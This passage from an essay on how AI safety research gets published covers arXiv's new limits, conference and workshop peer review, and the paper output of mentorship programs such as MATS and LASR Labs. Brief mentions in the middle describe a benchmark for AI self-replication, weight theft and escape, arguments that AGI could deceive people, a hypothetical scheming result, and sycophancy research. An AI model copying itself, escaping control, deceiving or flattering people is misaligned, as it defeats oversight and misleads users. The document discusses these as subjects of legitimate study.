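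This matters less to independent safety researchers than to newcomers at universities, because researchers without an institutional address generally needed an endorser already. The newcomers lost an advantage, including students who want to work on safety in a department where nobody else does. Both groups now benefit greatly from writing a first paper with someone who has already published on arXiv.

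In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence would include citations to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. Authors may still use AI if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result.

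Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers in a calendar month and have at most three submissions active at once. Rejected papers count towards the total, as Avasthi pointed out. The limit applies to the person who submits, not every author, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by having members take turns submitting. It rules out the suggestion that one volunteer could submit other people's forum posts in bulk, since a single account can submit at most 24 papers a year.

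Avasthi objected that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the limit as fair, saying that a small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools. Submissions rose again in the limit's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but moderation may not get faster soon.

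### Which safety writing arXiv now excludes

Experiments on AI models are the safety work least affected by these changes. A paper that trains a network, measures something and reports the result is the kind arXiv was built for, and few people write more than two a month. The losses fall mainly on three other kinds of writing:

- *Literature surveys.* A researcher who summarises dozens of interpretability papers, as one academic did on the Alignment Forum, now has to get the survey through a journal or conference first.
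- *Research agendas and arguments.* A paper that sets out open problems, or argues that a certain approach to alignment will fail, may count as a position paper. arXiv has also long listed proposals for future research among the things it usually refuses.
- *Early or informal work.* Short notes, student projects and conversational essays were already hard to place, and overworked moderators have little reason to be generous with them.

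Some of the field's best-known texts are close to these categories. The 2016 preprint *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, reviewed earlier research and proposed problems for others to work on, so a moderator applying today's rules could reasonably ask for proof of peer review. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is harder to classify because it argues for a view but also introduces concepts and analyses them at length. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* would have qualified because IJCAI had accepted it, but a similar survey can now be posted only after a peer-reviewed venue accepts it.

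For surveys and position papers, an arXiv preprint has therefore lost its main advantage over a conference paper, which is speed. Researchers can still post them on LessWrong without waiting, or use OSF, as Byrnes did, or PhilPapers, a philosophy archive that one of Brauner's readers recommended for its less strict moderation.

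## Peer review at conferences and workshops

The main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, send each paper to several referees, let its authors respond to criticism, and decide by a fixed date. Acceptance gives safety researchers credit that universities recognise. However, authors wait months for a decision, and the referees may never have worked on alignment.

### How NeurIPS reviews a paper

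Every author submitting to NeurIPS first needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that runs the review process. OpenReview activates profiles with an institutional email address immediately but may take two weeks to check others, according to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers. The authors then submit up to nine pages of main text in the conference's LaTeX template, without their names. References and appendices don't count toward the page limit.

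Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. They do not assign a paper to anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a person who has written a paper with one of its authors in the past three years. Each paper also has an area chair, an experienced researcher who oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision.

A reviewer writes an assessment and grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The area chair reads the reviews and tells the authors which criticisms are most likely to decide the outcome. The authors reply in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review. They may include new results but cannot submit a revised paper at this stage. Reviewers can change their scores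 after reading the rebuttal. The area chair then decides the outcome with a senior area chair, who keeps standards consistent across a group of about ten area chairs.

If NeurIPS accepts a paper, the authors get a tenth page and revise the text in response to the reviews, which become public. Someone also has to present the paper in person, or the conference may withdraw its acceptance. ICML and ICLR follow a similar process, but ICLR lets anyone read the submissions and reviews on OpenReview before the decision.

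### From a May deadline to a December meeting

The dates for 2026, from NeurIPS and its NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers, show how long this takes.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Authors submit the full paper, two days after the abstract | 0 |
| 29 May to 25 June | Reviewers write their reports | 23 to 50 |
| 6 to 13 July | Emergency reviewers fill gaps | 61 to 68 |
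| 13 to 22 July | Area chairs write their first assessments | 68 to 77 |
| 22 to 27 July | Authors read the reviews and write rebuttals | 77 to 82 |
| 27 July to 3 August | Authors, reviewers and area chairs discuss the paper | 82 to 89 |
| 3 to 10 August | Reviewers and area chairs continue without the authors | 89 to 96 |
| 24 September | Authors learn the decision | 141 |
| 6 to 13 December | The conference meets in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | 214 to 221 |

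The deadline fell on a Wednesday. Authors who posted the same paper on LessWrong that day could have had comments by the evening. If they had also submitted it to arXiv before the afternoon cutoff and moderation hadn't delayed it, academics could have read it that night, 11 weeks before the first review and 20 weeks before the decision.

NeurIPS allows authors to post non-anonymous preprints on arXiv, personal websites and social media, although it may penalise them for advertising a paper aggressively during review. Conference review therefore mainly delays a paper's recognition, since people can already read the preprint. Surveys and position papers are an exception, because arXiv now requires proof of peer review before accepting them.

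Most papers are also rejected at the first attempt. In 2025 the NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.52%) (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). A rejected paper can go to ICLR, whose deadline usually falls around the time of the NeurIPS decisions. Authors who need longer to revise can try ICML 2027, which has a deadline of 22 January and starts on 31 July (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*). They would then present the work almost 15 months after first submitting it.

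Journals with rolling deadlines avoid some of this waiting, and researchers who publish in them can still present at a conference. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS chose 88 journal papers for presentation alongside its own, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They include a method for detecting malicious prompts and an index that grades AI companies on transparency.

### Workshops as the way in

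Workshops give researchers an easier first attempt at peer review. For the 2026 NeurIPS workshops, the suggested submission date was 29 August and organisers had to reply by 29 September, so review took about a month. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning they publish no formal proceedings and authors can still submit the work to a main track. NeurIPS also lets authors submit a paper to such a workshop while the main track is considering it.

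Workshops also accept work that main-track reviewers would consider unfinished. The ICML 2026 workshop on pluralistic alignment (fitting AI to the differing values of a society) invited position papers, policy papers and work in progress, according to the events listing Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. A researcher used to writing forum posts could submit there without producing a full set of experiments.

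Safety workshops ran at three large conferences in 2019. Two of these were SafeAI, held at AAAI in Honolulu in January, and AISafety, held at IJCAI in Macao in August. Huáscar Espinoza, who worked on safety-critical engineering, organised both with academics including José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They covered topics from vehicles and other conventional safety-critical systems to the long-term risks of AI. Both published proceedings in a free online series, which made their papers easier to cite than most workshop papers.

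The third workshop, Safe Machine Learning, met at ICLR in New Orleans in May 2019. It was closer to the alignment community, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind was one of its organisers. The workshop's subtitle, "Specification, Robustness, and Assurance", repeated the three headings that DeepMind's safety team had used to describe its work the year before. Someone who studied noisy data could take part under these headings without holding any view about superintelligence.

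Krakovna also helped to organise the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and researchers including Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. It invited papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which included using machine learning to defend computer networks. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that analysed how their results related to the sources of AI risk. The prizes gave researchers writing ordinary machine learning papers a financial reason to connect their work with the concerns of the safety community.

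In July 2024 mechanistic interpretability, a branch of safety research that tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, had its own workshop at ICML in Vienna. Its organisers included Neel Nanda, whose post on grokking had been refused twice by arXiv in 2022, and university researchers such as Mor Geva and Max Tegmark. Further workshops on the subject followed at NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026.

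Workshop proposals now face strong competition. In 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, ICLR accepted 40 of 135, and ICML accepted 44 of 247. ICML had received about 150 the year before. According to Neu and Paquette's *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, ICML's two workshop chairs made the choice themselves, partly on personal taste. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful. Safety researchers who want a workshop therefore have to persuade people responsible for all of machine learning, which they don't have to do to start a discussion on the Alignment Forum.

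Judging by their titles, none of the 2026 NeurIPS workshops is a general safety workshop like the one in 2022. Safety is spread across workshops on the security of language models, the verification of agents, the scientific foundations of interpretability, and whether AI models can be trusted to grade one another. Agents in the Wild, a workshop on the safety and security of AI agents, held its second edition at ICML in July and has its third at NeurIPS in December. This variety gives authors more places to submit, but it makes workshop papers hard to count. For example, one 2026 paper on detecting hidden biases in language models appeared at four ICML workshops, according to Stanford AI Lab.

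The Stanford list also shows established groups using workshops alongside the main track. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had a main-track paper at ICML 2026 on biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Lamparth, Fein and others also presented a related workshop paper on how correcting one such bias can push a model towards another bias.

### Position tracks, AAAI and IASEAI

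Conferences have also created separate tracks for work that tends to fail ordinary review. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS tried one in 2025, accepting 40 of about 500 eligible papers. Reviewers for these tracks judge whether an argument is well supported and worth discussing, so authors do not have to present a new method. Acceptance also meets arXiv's new condition, which workshop review generally does not.

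In 2026 the position track at NeurIPS had the same May deadline and September decision date as the main track. Its chairs required people to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. In June they argued that papers written by AI create "an acute risk for the peer review system" (NeurIPS, 2026). After checking for AI-written text, they rejected 178 of the 969 submissions without review, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*.

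AAAI, a general AI conference, ran a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on AI alignment in 2025. A special track has its own call for papers and reviewing guidelines, but its papers appear in the main proceedings. Alignment researchers can therefore expect reviewers who have at least agreed to read about alignment, and their accepted papers still count as main conference publications.

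The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) started its own conference, which first met in Paris in February 2025. The second, in 2026, has formal proceedings under AAAI's copyright. They include *Mind the Gap!*, in which Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. IASEAI deliberately brings the two groups together. Papers there reach people already interested in the harms of AI, while a NeurIPS paper may reach attendees who came for other topics, such as robotics.

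### What referees reward

The NeurIPS scoring scale favours experiments. An overall score of 5 ("accept") requires "good-to-excellent evaluation", and the descriptions of both borderline scores give limited evaluation as an example of a reason to reject. In most papers, evaluation means testing a method on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and comparing it with baselines (existing or simpler methods). In its guidance to area chairs, NeurIPS lists a missing baseline and an error in a central proof as examples of problems that could decide whether a paper is accepted.

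Much safety research fits this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, presented ten papers at NeurIPS in 2025, according to its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). In one, researchers compared two ways of stopping people from retraining a model for harmful purposes, and found that removing harmful material from the training data could work ten times better than adding defences afterwards. The institute had also built a benchmark, RepliBench, based on the fear that an AI system might copy itself and escape control. Its 65 tasks test component skills, such as acquiring resources and stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). A referee who thinks escape unlikely can still judge whether the tasks measure those skills.

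Threat models are harder to judge this way. A threat model in AI safety is an account of how a system might cause harm, including the capabilities it would need and the safeguards that would have to fail. There may be no baseline to compare it with and no experiment that could settle whether it is right. Referees may therefore have little but their own sense of its plausibility to go on, whether they accept the paper or reject it for lack of evidence. This gives authors a reason to study the threats that are easiest to turn into benchmarks, which may not be the most serious.

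Soares and Farquhar both saw conferences as a poor fit for some alignment work, but the academic who had trouble joining the Alignment Forum found conferences easier to get into. His subject was interpretability, where researchers can usually offer experiments. These accounts are compatible if the difficulty depends mostly on the kind of paper and much less on whether it is about safety.

NeurIPS tells its area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", and that some papers do not need extensive experiments. In 2026 it asked authors to label their main contribution so that reviewers could apply suitable criteria. One label is for high-risk ideas with preliminary results. Another is for negative results, and could help researchers who show that a safeguard doesn't work. But NeurIPS warns that the bar for both is high, and expects most papers to use the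 general label.

Conceptual papers do sometimes pass peer review. ICLR 2024 accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. They argue that AGI trained with methods like today's could learn to deceive people in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests, and they cite published experiments to support each step. *Risks from Learned Optimization* made a related argument in 2019, when there was less evidence to draw on. It never appeared at a main conference, but safety researchers cite it widely.

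### Do outside referees catch more errors?

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that outside referees catch errors that sympathetic readers miss. If a researcher reports that a language model schemed against its developers, a forum reader who already expects models to scheme may go straight to the implications. A referee with no such expectation is more likely to ask whether the wording of the prompt explains the behaviour, or whether the result holds for other models. The referee also has to give reasons, and the authors have to answer them in front of an area chair.

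This argument is plausible for experiments, but referees check less than it requires. NeurIPS doesn't require them to read supplementary material or run the code. A reviewer who gives a confidence score of 3 out of 5, or "fairly confident", may not have carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Referees can notice that a conclusion goes beyond the reported results, but they seldom discover that the results are wrong.

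Reviewers' judgements vary a great deal. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. ICLR 2026 accepted at least one paper with an average score of 2.5 and rejected one with an average of 7, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*. Area chairs may have had good reasons to overrule the reviewers in such cases. But an author or employer can't treat a single acceptance or rejection as strong evidence of whether a paper is sound.

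The volume of papers makes careful reading harder. ICLR (2026) reported that it had 19,525 submissions in 2026, up 68% in a year, while its pool of reviewers grew by only 18%. It nearly doubled the number of area chairs. It also reported that reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per submission. The official acceptance rate of 27.4% counts the 5,042 withdrawn papers among the submissions. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision.

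ICML reported 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances. Sokolov and Kogan counted 7,896 main-track papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026, 50% more than the year before. Su and Su wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the number of good reviewers had grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. Some authors add to the load by submitting many papers with small variations on one theme, and generative AI has made this worse, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. One area chair, leimao, wrote in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* about having 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and finding it hard to fit them into working days and weekends.

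Organisers have responded by penalising late reviewers. At NeurIPS, these reviewers cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish, and in the worst cases the conference may reject those papers. NeurIPS extended similar rules to area chairs in 2026 (*Refining the Review Cycle*). These measures should make reviews more complete, but they don't increase reviewers' knowledge of alignment.

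AI could check papers more thoroughly, but the conferences disagree about whether to allow this. ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it, while ICML assigned each reviewer to either a strict or a permissive policy. NeurIPS forbids language models except in an experiment where reviewers may use an approved model on some of the papers they review. The experiment could give the conferences better evidence about whether AI improves reviews.

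Even careful referees normally judge results that no other team has reproduced. Independent replication is a stricter test, but conferences do little of it. NeurIPS made its reproducibility challenge an official track in 2026 but accepted only 16 papers, according to *MLRC 2026*. Each paper first had to pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, under rules that NeurIPS (2026) set out in May.

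Safety research may have the same weakness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice. Four were about training models from human feedback, three about red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) or safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. None cited a replication by another team, a third-party audit or red-teaming by outsiders that had tested its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance.

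Ten papers can show very little about a whole field. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the true share could be more than one in four. If one paper in ten had such verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 35% of the time. Navaie argues that even the upper limit is low enough to show that the practice is not common. That conclusion depends on the ten papers being representative and correctly coded, and Navaie coded all of them alone.

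The measure also makes a low result likely, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it comes out, so the paper cannot cite their work. The pilot has no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which might have done just as badly, and it does not compare reviewed with unreviewed safety papers. It therefore cannot show whether peer review makes safety research more reliable. Navaie is preparing a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. If that study also found no independent verification, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

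## How mentorship programs came to produce papers

A conference paper usually takes experiments, money for computing, co-authors who know what referees expect, and several months of free time. Many newcomers to AI safety lack these things. Mentorship programs, fixed-term fellowships that pair newer researchers with experienced ones, supply most of them.

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, has run fellowships since late 2021, mainly in Berkeley and London, and lets fellows and their mentors decide what to produce. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) requires each team of participants to write an academic-style paper. The AI company Anthropic set up its Fellows Program with the aim of making every fellow the first or joint first author of a paper. The first author is normally the person who did most of the work.

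### From application to submission at MATS

MATS described its winter program of 2023–24 stage by stage and surveyed the people in it. The program had 429 applicants and accepted about 15%, for a cohort of 63. MATS picked the mentors first, then let them choose their own fellows because it thought they could best judge who would contribute to their projects. Some mentors accepted a third of their applicants, and others accepted less than 3%.

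Several mentors gave applicants a small research task. Neel Nanda, whose group worked on interpretability, asked for about ten hours' work on an open problem. He took 30 people into an online course that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and accepted 10 of them, mainly on their results in the sprint. The successful pairs continued their projects, so they started the main program with some results. MATS also paid for a programming test, on which 40% of accepted fellows got a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Both kinds of test favour people who can run experiments quickly, a skill that helps much more with a conference paper than with a conceptual essay.

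Mentors then influenced what the fellows worked on. Most often they shaped a project with the fellow, but some assigned topics or offered a list. Nearly all of them (95%) said that one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects, so they had reason to want results they could use. One expected the cohort's projects to produce at least one high-impact paper at a top conference. Another, the theorist Vanessa Kosoy, praised MATS partly for the "valuable alignment forum posts" it had produced. What a fellow produced therefore depended a good deal on the mentor's field.

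Halfway through, each fellow submitted a research plan, which former fellows graded out of 100. A plan could earn 20 points for the threat it addressed, 40 for its explanation of how the work would reduce that threat, and 40 for its planned activities and outputs. The median score was 76. A fellow planning a series of forum posts could have earned full marks, so this stage favoured papers less than the others. But it rewarded fellows for committing to a definite output, and many reused parts of their plans in grant applications. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, gave money to 30 of the 42 fellows who applied.

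Each group could also have a research manager, a MATS staff member who asked the fellows every week what was holding them up and whether they needed more computing power, then passed the answers on to the mentor. One mentor said that the manager's knowledge of what structure readers would expect had helped a fellow write reports. By January 2026 MATS was also offering two kinds of help that a forum post seldom needs. It said research managers could help with conference submissions and publication, and fellows that summer were to get $12,000 each for computing.

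The ten-week main program was too short for most papers. Fellows finished it by giving ten-minute talks. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied for a four-month extension beginning in April 2024, based on their mentors' recommendations, the grades for their research plans, and whether they had found outside funding. MATS found that almost all of them wanted more time because their projects had only just gathered momentum and were far from publishable.

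The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, seven weeks into the extension, and the deadline for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability was a week later. MATS described these dates as important milestones that shaped what fellows focused on. Research managers gave particular attention to papers being prepared for conferences. LessWrong has no deadline, so a fellow who also wanted to write a post could leave it until after the paper.

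MATS has since made the extension much longer, at 6 to 12 months, and about three-quarters of fellows continue into it. By January 2026 it accounted for around 60% of fellows' total time at MATS. Reviewers assess the research plan and a poster without knowing whose they are, and MATS combines their verdicts with the mentor's endorsement. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the most recent main program ended on 4 December 2026, and the extension was due to start about two weeks later. Fellows who continue will then have about five weeks until the January deadline for ICML 2027.

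### A shift from posts to publishable projects

The early MATS cohorts published a lot on LessWrong. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed attendees of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication (45%), though some respondents had written conference and journal papers.

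Only 72 alumni replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. People with something to report may have been more willing to answer. The share of all alumni who had published could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of the others had, to about 85%, if all of them had. Most alumni were one to two years past their program, which is long enough to get a paper through review.

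MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* presents as successes two alumni who published their research in different places. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in the winter of 2022–23, published several pieces of interpretability research on LessWrong and went on to run Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London. He had already done doctoral research in machine learning, so he had less need of a paper to prove himself. Nina Panickssery attended the following summer. Her work there led to a paper on steering the language model Llama 2 by altering its internal activity, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. She then joined Anthropic.

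At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. The number had fallen during the program, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's program. MATS suggested that fellows had chosen publishable projects more deliberately "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work", which matched what its staff had noticed.

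This explanation is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. The two cohorts had different fellows and mentors, and fellows halfway through a promising paper may worry less about publication even if they have not published anything. The comparison does show that MATS by then treated a move towards publishable work as an improvement.

Halfway through the same program, MATS asked mentors which achievements each fellow was likely to be capable of within a year "if they wanted to". Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company, and 9 could found a safety research organisation.

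The 77% figure is a forecast of ability by people who had chosen these fellows and had an interest in their success. It does not measure how many went on to write such a paper. But MATS put a conference paper at the top of its list of possible achievements, and did not ask whether a fellow could write an influential forum post. Although MATS left the form of the output open, it had started to assess fellows partly by their prospects of publishing.

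MATS's general expectations are still broad. Its *Summer 2022*, which despite the title also covers arrangements for 2026, says fellows should finish with a "tangible research output". A talk at the closing symposium has met this requirement in the past.

### What the 2024 extension produced

The best evidence on how MATS projects turned out comes from the 2024 extension. About 75% of its fellows published their research, whether as a conference paper, an arXiv preprint, a forum post or code.

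MATS gave two incompatible figures for how many fellows passed peer review. It wrote in its summary that 75% published, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference", which is about 43% of all fellows. But it wrote in the main text that around 57% of "the total cohort" published a peer-reviewed paper.

The lower figure is slightly more likely, given how many people replied. MATS collected 16 replies to a survey at the end of the extension and 18 in a follow-up about five months later. No whole number of people out of 16, 18 or the full 36 rounds to 57%, but 8 out of 14 does, and 14 of the 18 people in the follow-up would be 78%, which MATS might have called "around 75%". This is weak evidence, because MATS presented the percentages in its main text as approximate. It is safest to conclude that between two-fifths and three-fifths of those who replied had a peer-reviewed paper. MATS did not say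 in the retrospective whether workshop papers counted.

Each sample is missing about half the cohort, and the first consisted mostly of people who had worked at the London office. However, the eventual share of fellows with a peer-reviewed paper could have been higher, because the follow-up ended in early December 2024. A fellow who had missed the NeurIPS deadline in May, or whose paper NeurIPS had rejected, could still have been waiting for a decision from ICLR.

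A third of the fellows produced less than they had hoped, a third about as much, and a third more. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work that outsiders could easily evaluate.

### Programs that start with a paper in mind

LASR Labs leaves fellows much less to decide. Its full-time program in London lasts 13 weeks. In the first week, fellows study a handful of possible projects and say which they prefer. LASR then sorts them into teams of three or four, and each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper with an experienced supervisor. Teams may post the paper as a preprint or submit it to a workshop or conference, so they can meet the requirement without passing peer review.

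In its call for the program starting in January 2027, LASR Labs contrasts this with programs built around "individual mentorship or open-ended exploration". The timetable also suits the conference calendar. The program ends on 9 April, and if NeurIPS keeps its early May deadline, teams will have about four weeks to strengthen their papers. The summer 2026 program ended on 16 October, after the suggested date for NeurIPS workshop submissions but three months before the ICML deadline.

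LASR Labs reports that three of its papers appeared in the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them as an oral presentation, which most accepted papers do not get. Another LASR paper won a best paper award at an ICML workshop that year. In an earlier call, LASR reported that NeurIPS had accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. For other years, LASR says only that its papers have appeared at leading conferences and workshops.

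An acceptance rate of one half is about twice the overall rate for the NeurIPS main track in 2025, but it is based on very few papers. If LASR was referring to the three main-conference papers, the cohort wrote six in all. Out of six papers of average quality, three or more would be accepted about 16% of the time. The result is encouraging for a group that included newcomers, but one good year is not enough to show that LASR papers usually do better than others.

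The Anthropic Fellows Program originally aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper, which required each of them to take a leading part in a project. In that respect its goal was more demanding than LASR's requirement, which a team of four meets with one paper even if one member did most of the work. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in an early cohort produced papers. That figure may include fellows who were not first authors and papers that did not pass peer review, so it does not measure how nearly the program met its aim.

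Anthropic's researchers also mentor a group within MATS, whose procedures make papers likely without requiring them. Mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to test ideas before stating their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions. Many fellows later get funding and further mentoring to finish the work, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper", according to *Autumn 2026*. The early tests probably weed out projects that would otherwise fail too late for fellows to start another.

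The three programs' published success rates cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. LASR's 50% is the share of its papers that one conference accepted. Anthropic's 80% is the share of fellows who produced a paper, whether or not a conference accepted it, and MATS's 75% also includes people who published only a blog post or code.

Fellowships in AI governance, which deals with laws, institutions and company policies, have less reason to insist on an academic format. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists reports, white papers, journal articles, newspaper opinion pieces and blog posts as possible outputs, depending on whom the fellow needs to reach. Government officials, for example, are unlikely to look for advice in machine learning conference papers. Technical programs probably emphasize papers partly because the companies and university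 departments that fellows hope to join know how to judge them.

### Running totals from MATS

MATS now advertises its publication record much as a university department would. When it invited applications for its ninth program, it counted more than 115 papers on arXiv. In its next call, for summer 2026, it reported more than 150 papers (MATS). By September 2026, the number on its website was over 220.

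| When MATS gave the total | Participants | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3.5 years | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| After 4 years | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 |
| September 2026 | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 of the papers, about a quarter of the total, have at least 59 citations each, so the citations do not all come from one or two famous papers.

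MATS has counted inconsistently. The number of participants fell slightly between the first two totals, and MATS included only arXiv papers in the first total but didn't specify where the papers in the later ones appeared. Citations more than doubled between January and September 2026, although the number of papers rose by less than 40%. Other researchers may have started citing the older papers much more often, or MATS may have changed how it counts. The totals are good evidence that people at MATS write many papers that others cite, but weak evidence about the rate of growth.

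There is roughly one paper for every three participants. This ratio understates how many participants helped write a paper, because several fellows may share one. It also includes recent arrivals, who have had less time to publish than people who finished years ago. A fair comparison between cohorts would count the papers each had published by the same point, perhaps two years after its main program.

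The totals also include work that MATS shares with others. Its website features *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which shows that AI assistants tend to tell people what they want to hear. MATS lists one of the paper's 19 authors as its fellow. MATS may have been essential to her contribution, but the paper might well have existed without the program.

Attribution to a particular cohort can be unreliable too. MATS's list of notable outputs from its summer 2024 program includes contributions to a paper on AI debate that won a best paper award at ICML 2024. ICML met that July, and authors submit papers months in advance, so the work must have begun before that summer's program, and the contributions probably came from an earlier cohort.

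### Does a paper reward the right work?

Conference review already encourages authors to choose problems that are easy to test, and a three-month program strengthens that incentive. A fellow has little reason to start on a question that could take three years or may produce nothing to submit. Programs that reward papers could therefore draw newcomers into the parts of the field where papers are easiest to produce.

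MATS's own recommendations partly support this objection. After the 2024 extension, it considered encouraging fellows to fit the scope of their projects to conference deadlines, so deadlines would partly determine how large a question they took on. MATS also counts knowing when to abandon a line of research as part of good research judgement, yet it welcomed signs that fellows were changing direction less often. Fellows are more likely to produce a paper if they stick with one project, but they sometimes learn more by discovering that the project was a mistake.

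Interpretability featured in 52% of final presentations in MATS's winter 2023–24 program. Fellows praised the software and tutorials available for it, which make it practical to get results in ten weeks. But MATS had chosen many mentors who worked on interpretability, and that alone could explain the high share. It planned to take fewer of them the next time. A program can correct this kind of imbalance by changing which mentors it invites, even if it still rewards papers.

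The programs also try to make fellows think about whether their work matters. More than half the marks for a MATS research plan depended on the threat and how the project would reduce it. LASR requires each project to address a concrete threat, and it sets aside the first week for choosing between projects because two equally well-executed ones "can differ enormously in how much they matter". These measures can steer a team away from a pointless paper, but they do less to encourage work on important questions that no team could answer in 12 weeks.

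Preparing material for assessment also takes time. One former fellow complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

The main reply is that newcomers need evidence of their ability that strangers can understand. An employer who has never heard of an applicant can read a paper, see who wrote it and learn whether referees accepted it. LASR promises participants "a published result and evidence that you can do research". One MATS alumnus said the skills and workshop paper from the program had led directly to a job in alignment. Another didn't want to write a LessWrong post that collected some votes and then "slipped into oblivion".

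Papers are imperfect evidence of what an individual can do. The mentor may have chosen the question, a research manager may have kept the project on schedule, and other people may have run the experiments. Anthropic's emphasis on first authorship partly addresses this problem, but an employer who wants to know whether an applicant can choose a good question still has to ask the mentor or set a test.

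The results of the 2024 extension also show that publishing did not guarantee a job. Most fellows wanted to join an established safety organisation or a leading AI company. Five months later, MATS could not find a clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. One person had joined such a company, but in a role outside safety. Of the 18 people in the follow-up, 3 were unemployed and 4 were pursuing doctorates. Eighteen people are too few to measure the value of a paper, and five months is a short time to find work. Still, many of these fellows had published, and competition for jobs was evidently so strong that a paper was often not enough.

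MATS warns applicants that it may be a poor fit if they mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal". That advice is hard to follow when MATS uses citations to measure its own success on its website. A fellow can believe the research matters most and still see that a paper will help with their next application.

### Why the figures don't show what the programs caused

Many fellows would probably have published without a program. Admission to MATS has become much harder, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a defence of its selection process. The acceptance rate fell from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025, or about 7% of people who completed every stage of the application. Later cohorts could therefore have written more papers simply because they contained stronger researchers.

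Some fellows were already on their way into the field. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one. When asked what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said work at a technology company outside alignment. The program may have made a large difference to this last group and a smaller one to those who would have had a mentor anyway.

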